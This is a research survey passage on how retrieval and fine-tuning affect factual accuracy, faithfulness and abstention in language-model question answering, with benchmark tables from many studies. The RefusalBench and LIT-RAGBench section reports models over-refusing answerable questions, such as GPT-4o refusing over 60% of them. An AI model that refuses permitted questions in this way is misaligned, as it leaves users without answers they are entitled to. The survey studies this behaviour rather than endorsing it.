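F1 is misleading here because it penalizes every word that isn't in the reference answer. One question asks where the band One Direction is from, and the reference answer is "London, England". The reply "One Direction are from London, England" has six words, two of which match, so its F1 is $2 \times 2/(6+2) = 0.5$. It scores 0 on exact match, which accepts only the reference answer, and 1 on recall. A model fine-tuned on the dataset has learned to write just "London, England", which scores 1 on all three measures.

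Annotators checked 1,200 replies from the prompted models to questions for which the search had found the gold passage, and judged 961 correct. Only 22% of these correct replies passed exact match, and only 39% scored at least 0.5 on F1. Recall matched the annotators' judgments better, with a rank correlation of 0.60 against 0.47 for F1, and GPT-4 as a judge reached 0.67. But recall favors long replies, which exact match and F1 penalize, because a longer reply has more chances to include the right words. Replies that annotators judged wrong averaged 0.23 on recall and 0.10 on F1. GPT-3.5's lead over FiD is small enough that verbosity could explain some of it, so the safest conclusion is that the best prompted models were about as accurate as the fine-tuned one. The prompted models were also far larger, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

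### Replies to gold and irrelevant passages

Adlakha and colleagues then gave the prompted models gold passages and had people judge whether the passages supported the replies. Of 544 replies, 85.3% were fully supported, 9.0% partly and 5.7% not at all. In one partly supported reply, GPT-3.5 gave a dragonfly's cruising speed as 10 to 15 miles per hour, while the passage gave about 9.9.

K-Precision was introduced to test more replies. It measures the share of a reply's words that occur in the gold passage. Flan-T5, which writes short answers, scored between 86% and 94%. GPT-3.5 scored between 66% and 81%, and Llama-2 between 65% and 76%. A reply can score high even when it contradicts the passage, so these scores are not rates of supported claims.

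K-Precision had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the human verdicts, close to GPT-4's 0.55. The critic trained on FaithDial had a correlation of only 0.11, and Knowledge F1, which had closely tracked hallucination rates across Shuster and colleagues' chatbots, had one of −0.10. Knowledge F1 is lower when a reply leaves out much of the passage, so a six-word answer drawn entirely from a 100-word passage scores only 11%.

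These tests left out FiD, so they do not show whether fine-tuning for question answering reduces unsupported content.

In the abstention test, the models received a passage that the search program had ranked just below the top thousand, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the passage didn't contain the answer. They also received the gold passage with the same instruction. The table shows how often they declined to answer, first with the irrelevant passage and then with the gold one.

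| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TopiOCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 92.0% / 24.8% | 77.1% / 1.6% | 40.8% / 7.7% |
| Alpaca | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 1.3% / 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.4% / 47.4% | 98.2% / 25.5% | 88.2% / 31.8% |
| Llama-2 | 97.8% / 57.8% | 97.7% / 61.5% | 79.1% / 52.4% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 nearly always declined when they should have, but they also declined many questions that the gold passage answered. Some of those refusals may have been right, since annotators in the human evaluation of faithfulness had excluded 56 of 600 replies because the supposed gold passage wasn't relevant to the question. The irrelevant passages also made the test easy, whereas a search program's usual mistake is to return a passage on the right subject that lacks the fact the user needs.

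### Deciding whether passages are sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the passages contained enough information to answer them. They defined passages as sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in them. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can use it while running. Passages can also meet the definition even if their information is wrong.

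The passages must answer the question without guesswork. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to identify Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

Joren and colleagues labeled 115 difficult examples by hand, according to whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question, and used them to test automatic methods. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. Checking whether the passages contained the reference answer gave the same label as the humans 81% of the time. Gemini classified the passages as sufficient for only 44.6% of the questions in Musique, a dataset that requires combining several facts, and for 77.4% in FreshQA, which supplies hand-picked web pages.

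Five models then answered the 115 hand-labeled questions. Another judge model compared each reply with the reference answer and classified it as correct, an abstention or a "hallucination", which here means a wrong answer. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| Model | Sufficient passages (63 questions) | Insufficient passages (52 questions) |
|---|---|---|
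| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 4.8 / 17.5 | 7.7 / 73.1 / 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

With so few questions, a 10-point difference between models means little. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers clearly rose, from 2 of 63 to 19 of 52, while GPT-4o's rate hardly changed.

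On the larger datasets, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 33% to 61% of the questions whose passages were insufficient. Some of these answers drew on facts stored in the model's weights, some supplied a single step missing from the passages, and some were correct guesses on yes/no questions. By the definitions used here, these answers were true but unsupported. A system that declined whenever the passages were insufficient would give none of these correct answers.

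### How a related passage leads to a wrong answer

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example of how relevance differs from sufficiency. The question is which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. One passage contains this story and names CERN, so it is sufficient even though the story is a legend. The other passage explains that a 404 error can come from a mistyped address or a page that has moved. It is relevant because it is entirely about 404 errors, but it is insufficient because it gives no hint of a laboratory.

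The second passage looks like the result of a successful search, but it lacks the answer. It matches the subject of the question, and an instruction to answer from it implies that the answer is there. If the passage also mentions something of the right type, such as another laboratory, the model can give that as its answer. Word-by-word generation has no step that checks whether the passage connects that candidate to the question. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of context makes models more confident.

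Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no passages and 66.1% when given insufficient passages. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the passages. The first rate covers the whole dataset, while the second covers only questions for which the passages were insufficient, and those questions may be harder.

### Fine-tuning with gold and distracting passages

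If a model learns only from examples in which the passage contains the answer, it may learn that the passage always does. Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested this on five datasets with about 3,000 training questions each. They fine-tuned some models only on gold passages, which contain the answer, and others on data in which distracting passages replaced 20% or 50% of the gold ones. The distracting passages had little or no overlap with the answer but came from the top ten search results, so they were much harder to dismiss than passages ranked below the top thousand.

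The target answer was the same whichever passage the model received. When the passage was unhelpful, Shen and colleagues wanted the model to fall back on its parametric knowledge, and they instructed it to do so in the prompt. They did not count abstention as a success.

The table shows recall for Llama-2-7B with full fine-tuning, first with gold passages and then with distracting ones. AmbigQA is a cleaned-up version of Natural Questions, ePQA has questions about Amazon products, and SciQ has science questions.

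| Dataset | Prompted | Trained on gold only | 20% distracting | 50% distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 68.4 / 33.5 | 78.1 / 11.0 | 79.9 / 34.4 | 76.0 / 36.3 |
| ePQA | 61.4 / 44.9 | 78.3 / 40.1 | 77.2 / 44.7 | 78.0 / 51.5 |
| Musique | 43.6 / 10.5 | 32.7 / 4.0 | 50.8 / 10.5 | 51.4 / 8.1 |
| SciQ | 66.8 / 39.8 | 82.8 / 32.0 | 81.1 / 50.8 | 80.2 / 50.9 |
| TopiOCQA | 34.4 / 22.7 | 70.8 / 20.2 | 69.9 / 36.4 | 70.0 / 38.0 |

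Training on gold passages improved extraction on four of the five datasets and doubled recall on TopiOCQA. But on AmbigQA, the trained model's recall was only 11.0 when it was given a distracting passage, compared with 43.3 for a version fine-tuned and tested without passages. The model often had the answer in its weights but answered from the passage instead. Each dataset had 200 test questions, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but all five models in the study handled distracting passages worse on both AmbigQA and SciQ after full fine-tuning on gold passages.

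Mixing in distracting passages removed most of this harm and barely lowered scores when the passage contained the answer. But the improvement with distracting passages comes from answering from memory, so a higher score on this test can mean more unsupported content.

Shen and colleagues also concluded that LoRA preserves resistance to distraction better than full fine-tuning, but the evidence is mixed. On AmbigQA, LoRA was no better for the 7-billion-weight models. It looked much better for the largest model, Vicuna-33B, but its score of 53.25 is identical to that model's score before fine-tuning, which may be a copying error.

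Prompting alone didn't stop distracting passages from lowering recall either. GPT-4's recall on AmbigQA was 71.1 without a passage, 90.0 with the gold passage and 52.5 with a distracting one.

### RAFT

In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) describe a better-known recipe that uses distractors, Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning. It trains a model to answer questions about a fixed collection of documents, such as one company's files. They compare it to studying for an open-book exam. The training data takes four steps to prepare.

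1. Pair each question with the gold document that answers it.
2. Add four distractor documents that do not.
3. Have GPT-4 write an answer that reasons step by step and quotes the gold document word for word.
4. In a fraction $1-P$ of the examples, leave out the gold document but keep the same answer.

The last step is meant to make the model memorize some of the collection. The best value of $P$ varied between 40% and 100% across datasets. *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (2025), which uses RAFT as a baseline, tunes this share separately for each dataset.

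Zhang, Patil and colleagues applied RAFT to Llama-2-7B and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers without documents. The last three datasets in the table test whether a model can write correct calls to software libraries. All figures are percentages.

| Model | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | HuggingFace | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, prompted with documents | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 43.1 |
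| Fine-tuned and tested without documents | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Fine-tuned without documents, tested with them | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| RAFT without written reasoning | 68.3 | 25.6 | 59.1 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted with documents | 71.6 | 41.5 | 29.1 | 60.2 | 65.6 |

RAFT's 35-point gain over prompted Llama-2 on HotpotQA probably comes more from answer style than from better reading. Zhang, Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the base model scored badly because its style didn't match the reference answers. Adlakha and colleagues had already found that only 1.4% of Llama-2-7B's replies on HotpotQA matched the reference answer exactly, although its recall was 69.8%.

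RAFT's gains over ordinary fine-tuning, a fairer baseline, vary by dataset. On Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, RAFT did no better than a model that had memorized the answers and was given no documents. On HuggingFace it gained 13 points, but without the written reasoning it scored slightly below that baseline. The reasoning therefore seems to matter at least as much as the distractors.

When the gold document is missing from a RAFT training example, the target is still a confident answer that quotes the missing document, so RAFT does not teach abstention. Training on these targets could teach a model to invent quotations. The experiments don't show whether it does, because they measured only whether the final answer was correct.

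### Fine-tuned models that do worse with retrieval

The third row of the RAFT table also shows that retrieval can hurt a fine-tuned model. Supplying documents to the model fine-tuned without them lowered its score on four of the five datasets, including a 26-point drop on TensorFlow Hub.

Barnett, Brannelly and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning or Fine-Failing?*, found a similar problem when they compared fine-tuned models with their base models in the same retrieval system. They trained Llama 2 and a Mistral model on 200, 500 or 1,000 question–answer pairs from biomedicine, Google searches or research papers. A judge model scored accuracy and completeness from 1 to 5. The base models scored higher in every comparison except one tie. In the worst case, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 4.38 to 3.14 and its completeness from 4.55 to 2.35 after training on 200 pairs. More data did not reliably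 help. On research papers, the Mistral model's accuracy fell from 4.04 with 500 pairs to 3.28 with 1,000.

The especially large fall in completeness suggests that the models had partly learned to give shorter answers, which the judge marked down. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and that they tried few settings. Their results are a reason for caution about quick fine-tuning on a few hundred pairs, but don't show that all fine-tuning harms retrieval.

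### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Joren and colleagues tried to teach Mistral-7B to abstain. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 2,000 questions with passages, and in some versions replaced 20% of the answers with "I don't know". These are the results on Musique.

| Version of Mistral-7B | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with passages | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the reference answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
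| "I don't know" for a random 20% | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" for 20% with insufficient passages | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

All three fine-tuned versions abstained less and gave more wrong answers than the prompted model, and the results on HotpotQA followed the same pattern. The training data may explain much of this. On HotpotQA, about 56% of the training examples had insufficient passages, but only 20% of all examples received the new answer, so roughly 700 of the 2,000 examples still trained the model to answer without enough evidence. Joren and colleagues also kept whichever version of each model gave the most correct answers, which favors versions that rarely abstain.

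Leaving the model's weights unchanged and deciding afterwards whether to show each answer worked better than changing the weights. A small logistic regression estimates the chance that an answer is wrong from the model's own stated confidence and a second model's judgment of whether the passages are sufficient. The system withholds the answer if that chance exceeds a cutoff chosen by the developer. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised accuracy on the questions answered by up to about 10 points for Gemma on HotpotQA, but it made no difference for Gemma on Musique.

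### One question under four kinds of training

Suppose a user asks when the Harbour Museum opened, and the correct answer is 1931. The gold passage gives this date. The distracting passage states only that the Harbour Theatre next door opened in 1958. In the third case, the search returns nothing.

| Training | Gold passage | Distracting passage | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passages only | 1931 | 1958 | A short guess |
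| Gold and distracting passages, always with the true answer | 1931 | 1931 if the weights hold it, otherwise a guess | The same |
| RAFT | 1931, with a quotation from the passage | 1931 if the model memorized it, perhaps with an invented quotation | The same |
| "I don't know" for every insufficient passage | 1931 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

The table shows what each kind of training rewards, and real models often fall short of it, as Mistral did. Only the training in the last row rewards faithful answers in every column. The training in the second and third rows may produce more correct answers, which makes it attractive for encyclopaedic questions. It helps little with a question about last week's company policy, because the model's weights can't hold the answer unless someone has trained the model on it.

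### Abstention in newer models

The newest model in the experiments above dates from 2024. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. They took questions that leading models could answer and had language models introduce a flaw into the question or the passages. The flaw could be missing information, a contradiction, an ambiguity, a false premise, the wrong level of detail or a request for an opinion. The tested model was supposed to answer if the flaw was mild, and otherwise to decline and give the correct reason.

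Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy with a single passage (73.0%), and DeepSeek-R1 had the best with several documents (47.4%). These figures understate how often models noticed a problem, because a refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure. Missing information was the easiest reason to identify, and models also gave it as the reason when the problem was a different flaw. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the single-passage questions it should have declined, but it refused over 60% of those it should have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4, which abstained well when it should but had an over-refusal rate of 25.9%, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

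The most recent test uses *Minecraft*, a video game whose makers keep adding items. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) gave 27 models access to the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025. They wrote 700 questions that could be answered from this version and 300 about later additions. One of the 300 was how many armor points copper horse armor provides, but the old wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered 0 because, it said, no such item existed. The researchers counted only the first kind of reply as a correct abstention, because old documents can't show that an item doesn't exist today.

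| Condition | Correct abstention, unanswerable questions | Accuracy, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Thakur and colleagues found that, averaged over 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, retrieval made models much more likely to abstain correctly on questions that had no answer in the documents. Joren and colleagues found that passages made models abstain less, but they counted abstentions on all questions, including those that the passages answered, where fewer abstentions are an improvement. The models that Thakur and colleagues tested also often denied that an unfamiliar item existed, and with retrieval they could instead say that the passages didn't mention it.

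Passages that are related to the question but don't answer it remain a problem. Each question came with a short scene about the player, such as riding a horse across the plains, which drew familiar passages into the search results. Removing the scene raised correct abstention in all 10 models tested. Further searching can also lead to unsupported answers. GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after further searches it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also reduced correct abstention. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, likewise found that longer retrieved contexts bring in irrelevant text that makes answers worse.

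With one search, how often a model correctly abstained was not significantly associated with its size or release date, while accuracy on answerable questions rose with size. The result for release date changes if denials that an item exists also count as abstentions. Three small models fine-tuned to abstain did so more often than their base models, but they also declined more questions they could have answered. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, abstained correctly 89.3% of the time but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

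### How the wording of a question changes what the search finds

The same model can also answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured this with multiple-choice questions, counting any factually wrong choice as a hallucination. They varied the prompt, for instance by shuffling the options, and calculated the share of questions whose answers changed. On Med-HALT, a medical dataset, the accuracy of GPT-NeoX-20B stayed close to 29% whatever the prompt, but its answers to 52% of the questions changed.

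Ganesh and colleagues found that retrieval reduced the overall number of wrong answers but introduced a new source of inconsistency, because changing the prompt also changes which passages the search returns. Suppose each of two wordings retrieves the gold passage for 80% of questions, independently of the other. Then for $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of questions, only one of the wordings retrieves the passage. Testing either wording alone would give the same 80% and would not show that retrieval depended on the user's phrasing for nearly a third of the questions.

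## Facts taught by fine-tuning and facts supplied with the question

Many of the fine-tuned models in the previous section had learned to read passages. A developer can instead fine-tune a model on the documents themselves, so that the facts enter its weights and it needs no document to answer questions. Researchers call this knowledge injection. For example, a company might train a model on its product manuals and then run it without a search program. Because there is no supplied text to check a reply's faithfulness against, most studies of knowledge injection count correct answers and usually use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer.

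### Learning about recent events

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on three models with 7 billion weights each. To make sure the facts were new, the researchers collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote 910 four-option multiple-choice questions from individual passages, and the researchers checked them by hand.

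Fine-tuning trained the models to predict each next token of the articles, as in their original training, for up to five passes. Another version also trained on ten paraphrases of each passage. For retrieval, a search program compared embeddings to choose up to five passages and added them to the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Documents | Mistral | Llama-2 | Orca-2 |
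|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Articles | None | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Articles and paraphrases | None | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| None | Retrieved | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Articles | Retrieved | 81.0 | 32.6 | 82.0 |
| Articles and paraphrases | Retrieved | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

Retrieval raised accuracy by 23 to 42 points. Training on the articles alone raised it by 2 to 6 points for two models and lowered Llama-2's accuracy to below the 25% expected from guessing. Adding paraphrases helped every model, and accuracy rose steadily with their number, but training with ten paraphrases gave only 17% to 27% of the gain from retrieval.

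Ovadia and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize a sentence without learning the fact in it. A model that has memorized "The Harbour Museum opened in 1931" may still fail to answer "Which museum opened in 1931?" Paraphrases present the fact in more of the forms a question might take.

This test suited retrieval because each question came from a single passage, and finding that passage was enough to answer it. On existing exam questions in subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, retrieval still beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons, but often by only a few points. Those retrieval scores are also slightly inflated because they use the number of passages that worked best on the same questions.

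### Known and unknown training facts

Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model worse at questions it could already answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first asked the model each question 170 times, using ten sets of worked examples. With each set, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next token and 16 answers with some random variation. They then sorted the facts by how often the model answered correctly.

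| Category | Most likely answer | Randomly varied answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

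The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference at this stage. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything, and the unknown facts had done clear harm. A simple regression described the pattern well:

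$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the number of training examples and each $N$ counts the examples of that type that the model has learned so far. If half of the training facts are unknown, learning them all should cost $8.3 \times 0.5 \approx 4.2$ points. The measured drop between the early stop and 50 passes was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

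The damage was much larger when every training fact was unknown. Accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% after 50 passes. With only highly known training facts, it fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%, so the length of training was not harmful in itself. Errors also spread to other kinds of question. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of organizations.

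Fifty passes is far more than most developers use, and stopping training early avoids most of the harm. But the model will not have learned most of the new facts by then, so stopping early doesn't help a developer who wants to teach them.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all test questions, correct answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% and wrong answers from 57.0% to 22.4%. Joren and colleagues had much less success when they taught Mistral-7B to abstain, perhaps because many training questions whose passages were insufficient still had confident answers.

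### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that rewarding a model during training for answers it has no basis for may teach it a habit of guessing. Two later studies looked for a more specific cause.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them through rephrased biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those 2,000. When the fine-tuning questions on one attribute were instead about people the model had not been taught about, its accuracy on that attribute for known people fell from 54.0% to 24.9%, averaged over the four attributes. Even a few unknown facts seriously reduced accuracy if the training data contained no known facts of the same type.

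Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. After training on unknown people, the model gave less weight to the person's name when it began its answer. The rest of the question, such as "When was ... born?", could apply to anyone, so a model that relies on it will produce a plausible year for the wrong person. Penalizing changes in the attention layers during training reduced the errors, which suggests that attention is part of the cause. It can't be the whole cause, because on a test of real facts the penalty reduced errors even though attention to the names fell further.

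The errors spread mainly through similar wording. Training on unknown facts lowered performance by 16.6% on tasks that resembled the training task in wording but not in meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Dang and colleagues repaired much of the damage by adding known facts at the end of training, which worked better than mixing the same facts in throughout.

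Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the harm on newer models. As Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 8,000 new facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known well fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. To find out why, they taught it the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. Teaching it a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, but teaching it a million with codes lowered it by at most 4. A habit of guessing should have done similar harm in both cases, so this is good evidence that such a habit is not the main explanation.

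They explain the difference with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$ and each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. When the model learns that a new subject $x'$ has the answer $a$, the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x$ changes by about

$$\Delta s_y(x) \approx \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{x'},\, k_x\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is large when the two subjects have similar vectors. Fine-tuning on the statement that Bergadena is in Greece therefore shifts the answer for Milan towards Greece, while fine-tuning on the same statement about a random code hardly affects the answer for Milan.

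This account fits only loosely with the one based on attention. Kaplan and colleagues found almost the full loss when they froze the attention weights and trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The damage can therefore occur without any change to the attention weights, although what the model attends to could still shift as its other layers change.

The proposed remedy, self-distillation, penalizes the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. It reduced the loss of accuracy on known facts to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it. The loss was also smaller in more ordinary fine-tuning. After standard training on 15,000 general instructions, accuracy on known facts was 2.6 points below the original model's.

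### A small model trained on software documentation

In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) tested a setup that a small organization might try. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on 1,260 questions and answers about the Lamini software library. GPT-4 compared the model's replies to test questions with reference answers and judged 43.9% correct, 37.8% correct with added details, and 18.4% wrong. These percentages match 43, 37 and 18 replies out of 98, although the test set had 140 questions.

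The first two groups together give an accuracy of about 80%, but the test questions were very similar to the training questions, and some were easy. One asked whether users could fine-tune Lamini's models on their own data, and the answer was yes. The study reports no scores for the model before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much the training contributed to this accuracy.

Roughly 40% of replies contained added details, which Porwal and colleagues attribute to the model's original training. The reply about fine-tuning, for example, also discussed the cost of computing power. GPT-4 checked only whether such details were in the reference answer, so this percentage is not an error rate.

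The model did much worse when asked about individual functions and parameters of the library. Porwal and colleagues tested 39 names. Of these, 23, such as "cancel_job", hinted at their purpose, and 16, such as "test_cache", did not. Only names that passed one test went on to the next.

| Test | Names that hint at their purpose | Uncommon names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what the function does | 20 of 23 | 3 of 16 |
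| Give the name when told the purpose | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Pick the name from five options | 1 of 9 | None left to test |

The reported 0% recall for uncommon names therefore rests on only three names. The 3 correct descriptions out of 16 are better evidence that the model had learned little about them. It may also have worked out many of the other descriptions from the names themselves, since it later picked the right name from five options no more often than chance.

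Porwal and colleagues gave the original Llama-2 the relevant questions and answers and asked it to summarize them as reference descriptions. They trusted these summaries enough to use them as the standard for the fine-tuned model, but did not directly compare fine-tuning with supplying the knowledge in the prompt. They acknowledge that a larger model or more training data might have produced better results.

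### Teaching style

Fine-tuning has a better record with style than with facts. In *KnowSLM*, Harbola and Purwar (2025) fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 on synthetic conversations. A few hundred examples were enough for it to adopt a poetic tone on request. On 30 questions about facts new to the model, a judge model preferred retrieval for knowledge, while the fine-tuned version did fairly well on tone and conciseness. Thirty questions and one judge are weak evidence, but another experiment shows how fine-tuning can fail with facts. After training on 7,556 conversations about food in Delhi, the model tended to recommend the restaurants that appeared most often in its training data, even when they did not suit the request.

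There is less evidence that fine-tuning teaches vocabulary. Porwal and colleagues' model used 2.36 technical terms per reply, compared with 1.58 in the reference answers, but its replies were almost twice as long, so it used fewer terms per word. Cai and colleagues' mobile phone study is more encouraging. Their fine-tuned GPT-2 gave customers the information they wanted more often than a prompted GPT-3.5, which could get the company's terms wrong.

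### Teaching facts through hundreds of rewrites

The strongest case for putting facts into weights comes from experiments with far more than ten paraphrases. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), a language model lists the people, places and things in a set of documents and writes new texts about how they are related. Llama 3 8B was trained on 455 million tokens of this text, roughly 350 times the length of the original documents. Its accuracy on questions about the documents, with no document supplied, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. This was over 80% of the gain from retrieval.

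The variety of the training text matters as well as its quantity. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that repeatedly rephrasing a small set of documents soon stops helping much. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model devise its own ways of studying each document, such as different ways to rewrite it. A model with 8 billion weights trained this way answered 66% of a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia, compared with about 16% after ordinary fine-tuning.

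In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined rewritten documents with synthetic questions and explained answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on material from three question sets: QuALITY (long texts), LongHealth (patient records) and FinanceBench (company reports). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Model | Trained, no documents | Original model with retrieval | Trained model with retrieval |
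|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama | 68.2 | 65.3 | 69.7 |
| | Qwen | 70.1 | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| LongHealth | Llama | 71.2 | 70.0 | 80.3 |
| | Qwen | 76.7 | 73.7 | 82.3 |
| FinanceBench | Llama | 52.6 | 48.0 | 54.3 |
| | Qwen | 55.5 | 58.8 | 60.2 |

Training alone beat retrieval in five of the six comparisons, but most of these leads could be due to chance, because LongHealth has only 400 questions and FinanceBench 150. The clearest is Llama's 2.9-point lead on QuALITY, which has 4,609 questions. A safer conclusion is that intensive training can match retrieval, which is still a far better result than Ovadia and colleagues' models achieved. However, retrieval here supplied eight extracts, and the experiment doesn't show that training would match supplying the whole text. A developer could often do that, since the texts in QuALITY average about 6,000 tokens.

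According to Han and colleagues, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights needs about 102 times as much synthetic text as original text to match retrieval on QuALITY, and one with 1.7 billion weights needs 813 times as much. They estimate that their largest run would take 18.5 hours on a single H100 chip at peak speed. A real run would take longer, but many companies could afford it. *DKL* (2026) reports a method that needs much less synthetic data.

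When a manual changes, adding the new version to a search index is still much easier than retraining a model. Han and colleagues also did not measure whether their models forgot other facts. They mixed in general web text to limit forgetting, but they describe forgetting as a problem for future work.

### Trained facts and retrieved documents together

In Han and colleagues' experiment, the trained models did best when they also had retrieved documents. With retrieval, they scored on average 5.9 points higher than the original models did with it. *Synthetic continued pretraining* likewise found that trained and retrieved knowledge complemented each other.

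Other studies found that combining fine-tuning with retrieval worked less well than retrieval alone. In Ovadia and colleagues' test on recent events, every fine-tuned model did worse with retrieval than the original model. Lakatos, Pollner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and fine-tuning*, found the same for Llama-2-7B on questions about corn farming, urban monitoring and COVID-19. They scored how similar each answer was in meaning to a reference answer, with 1 being a perfect match. With retrieval, the original model scored 0.545 and the fine-tuned one 0.306, which was lower than the original model's 0.335 without documents. The fine-tuned model did best when the search filter was so strict that it rejected almost every passage.

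Lakatos and colleagues interpret the lower similarity as more hallucination, but they did not check whether individual claims were true or supported. Their training examples contained questions without passages and were at most 256 tokens long, whereas the retrieved text could fill an input of 4,096 tokens, so fine-tuning may instead have made the model worse at using long inputs. The RAFT experiments and Barnett and colleagues' study also found that fine-tuning could make a model perform worse with retrieved documents.

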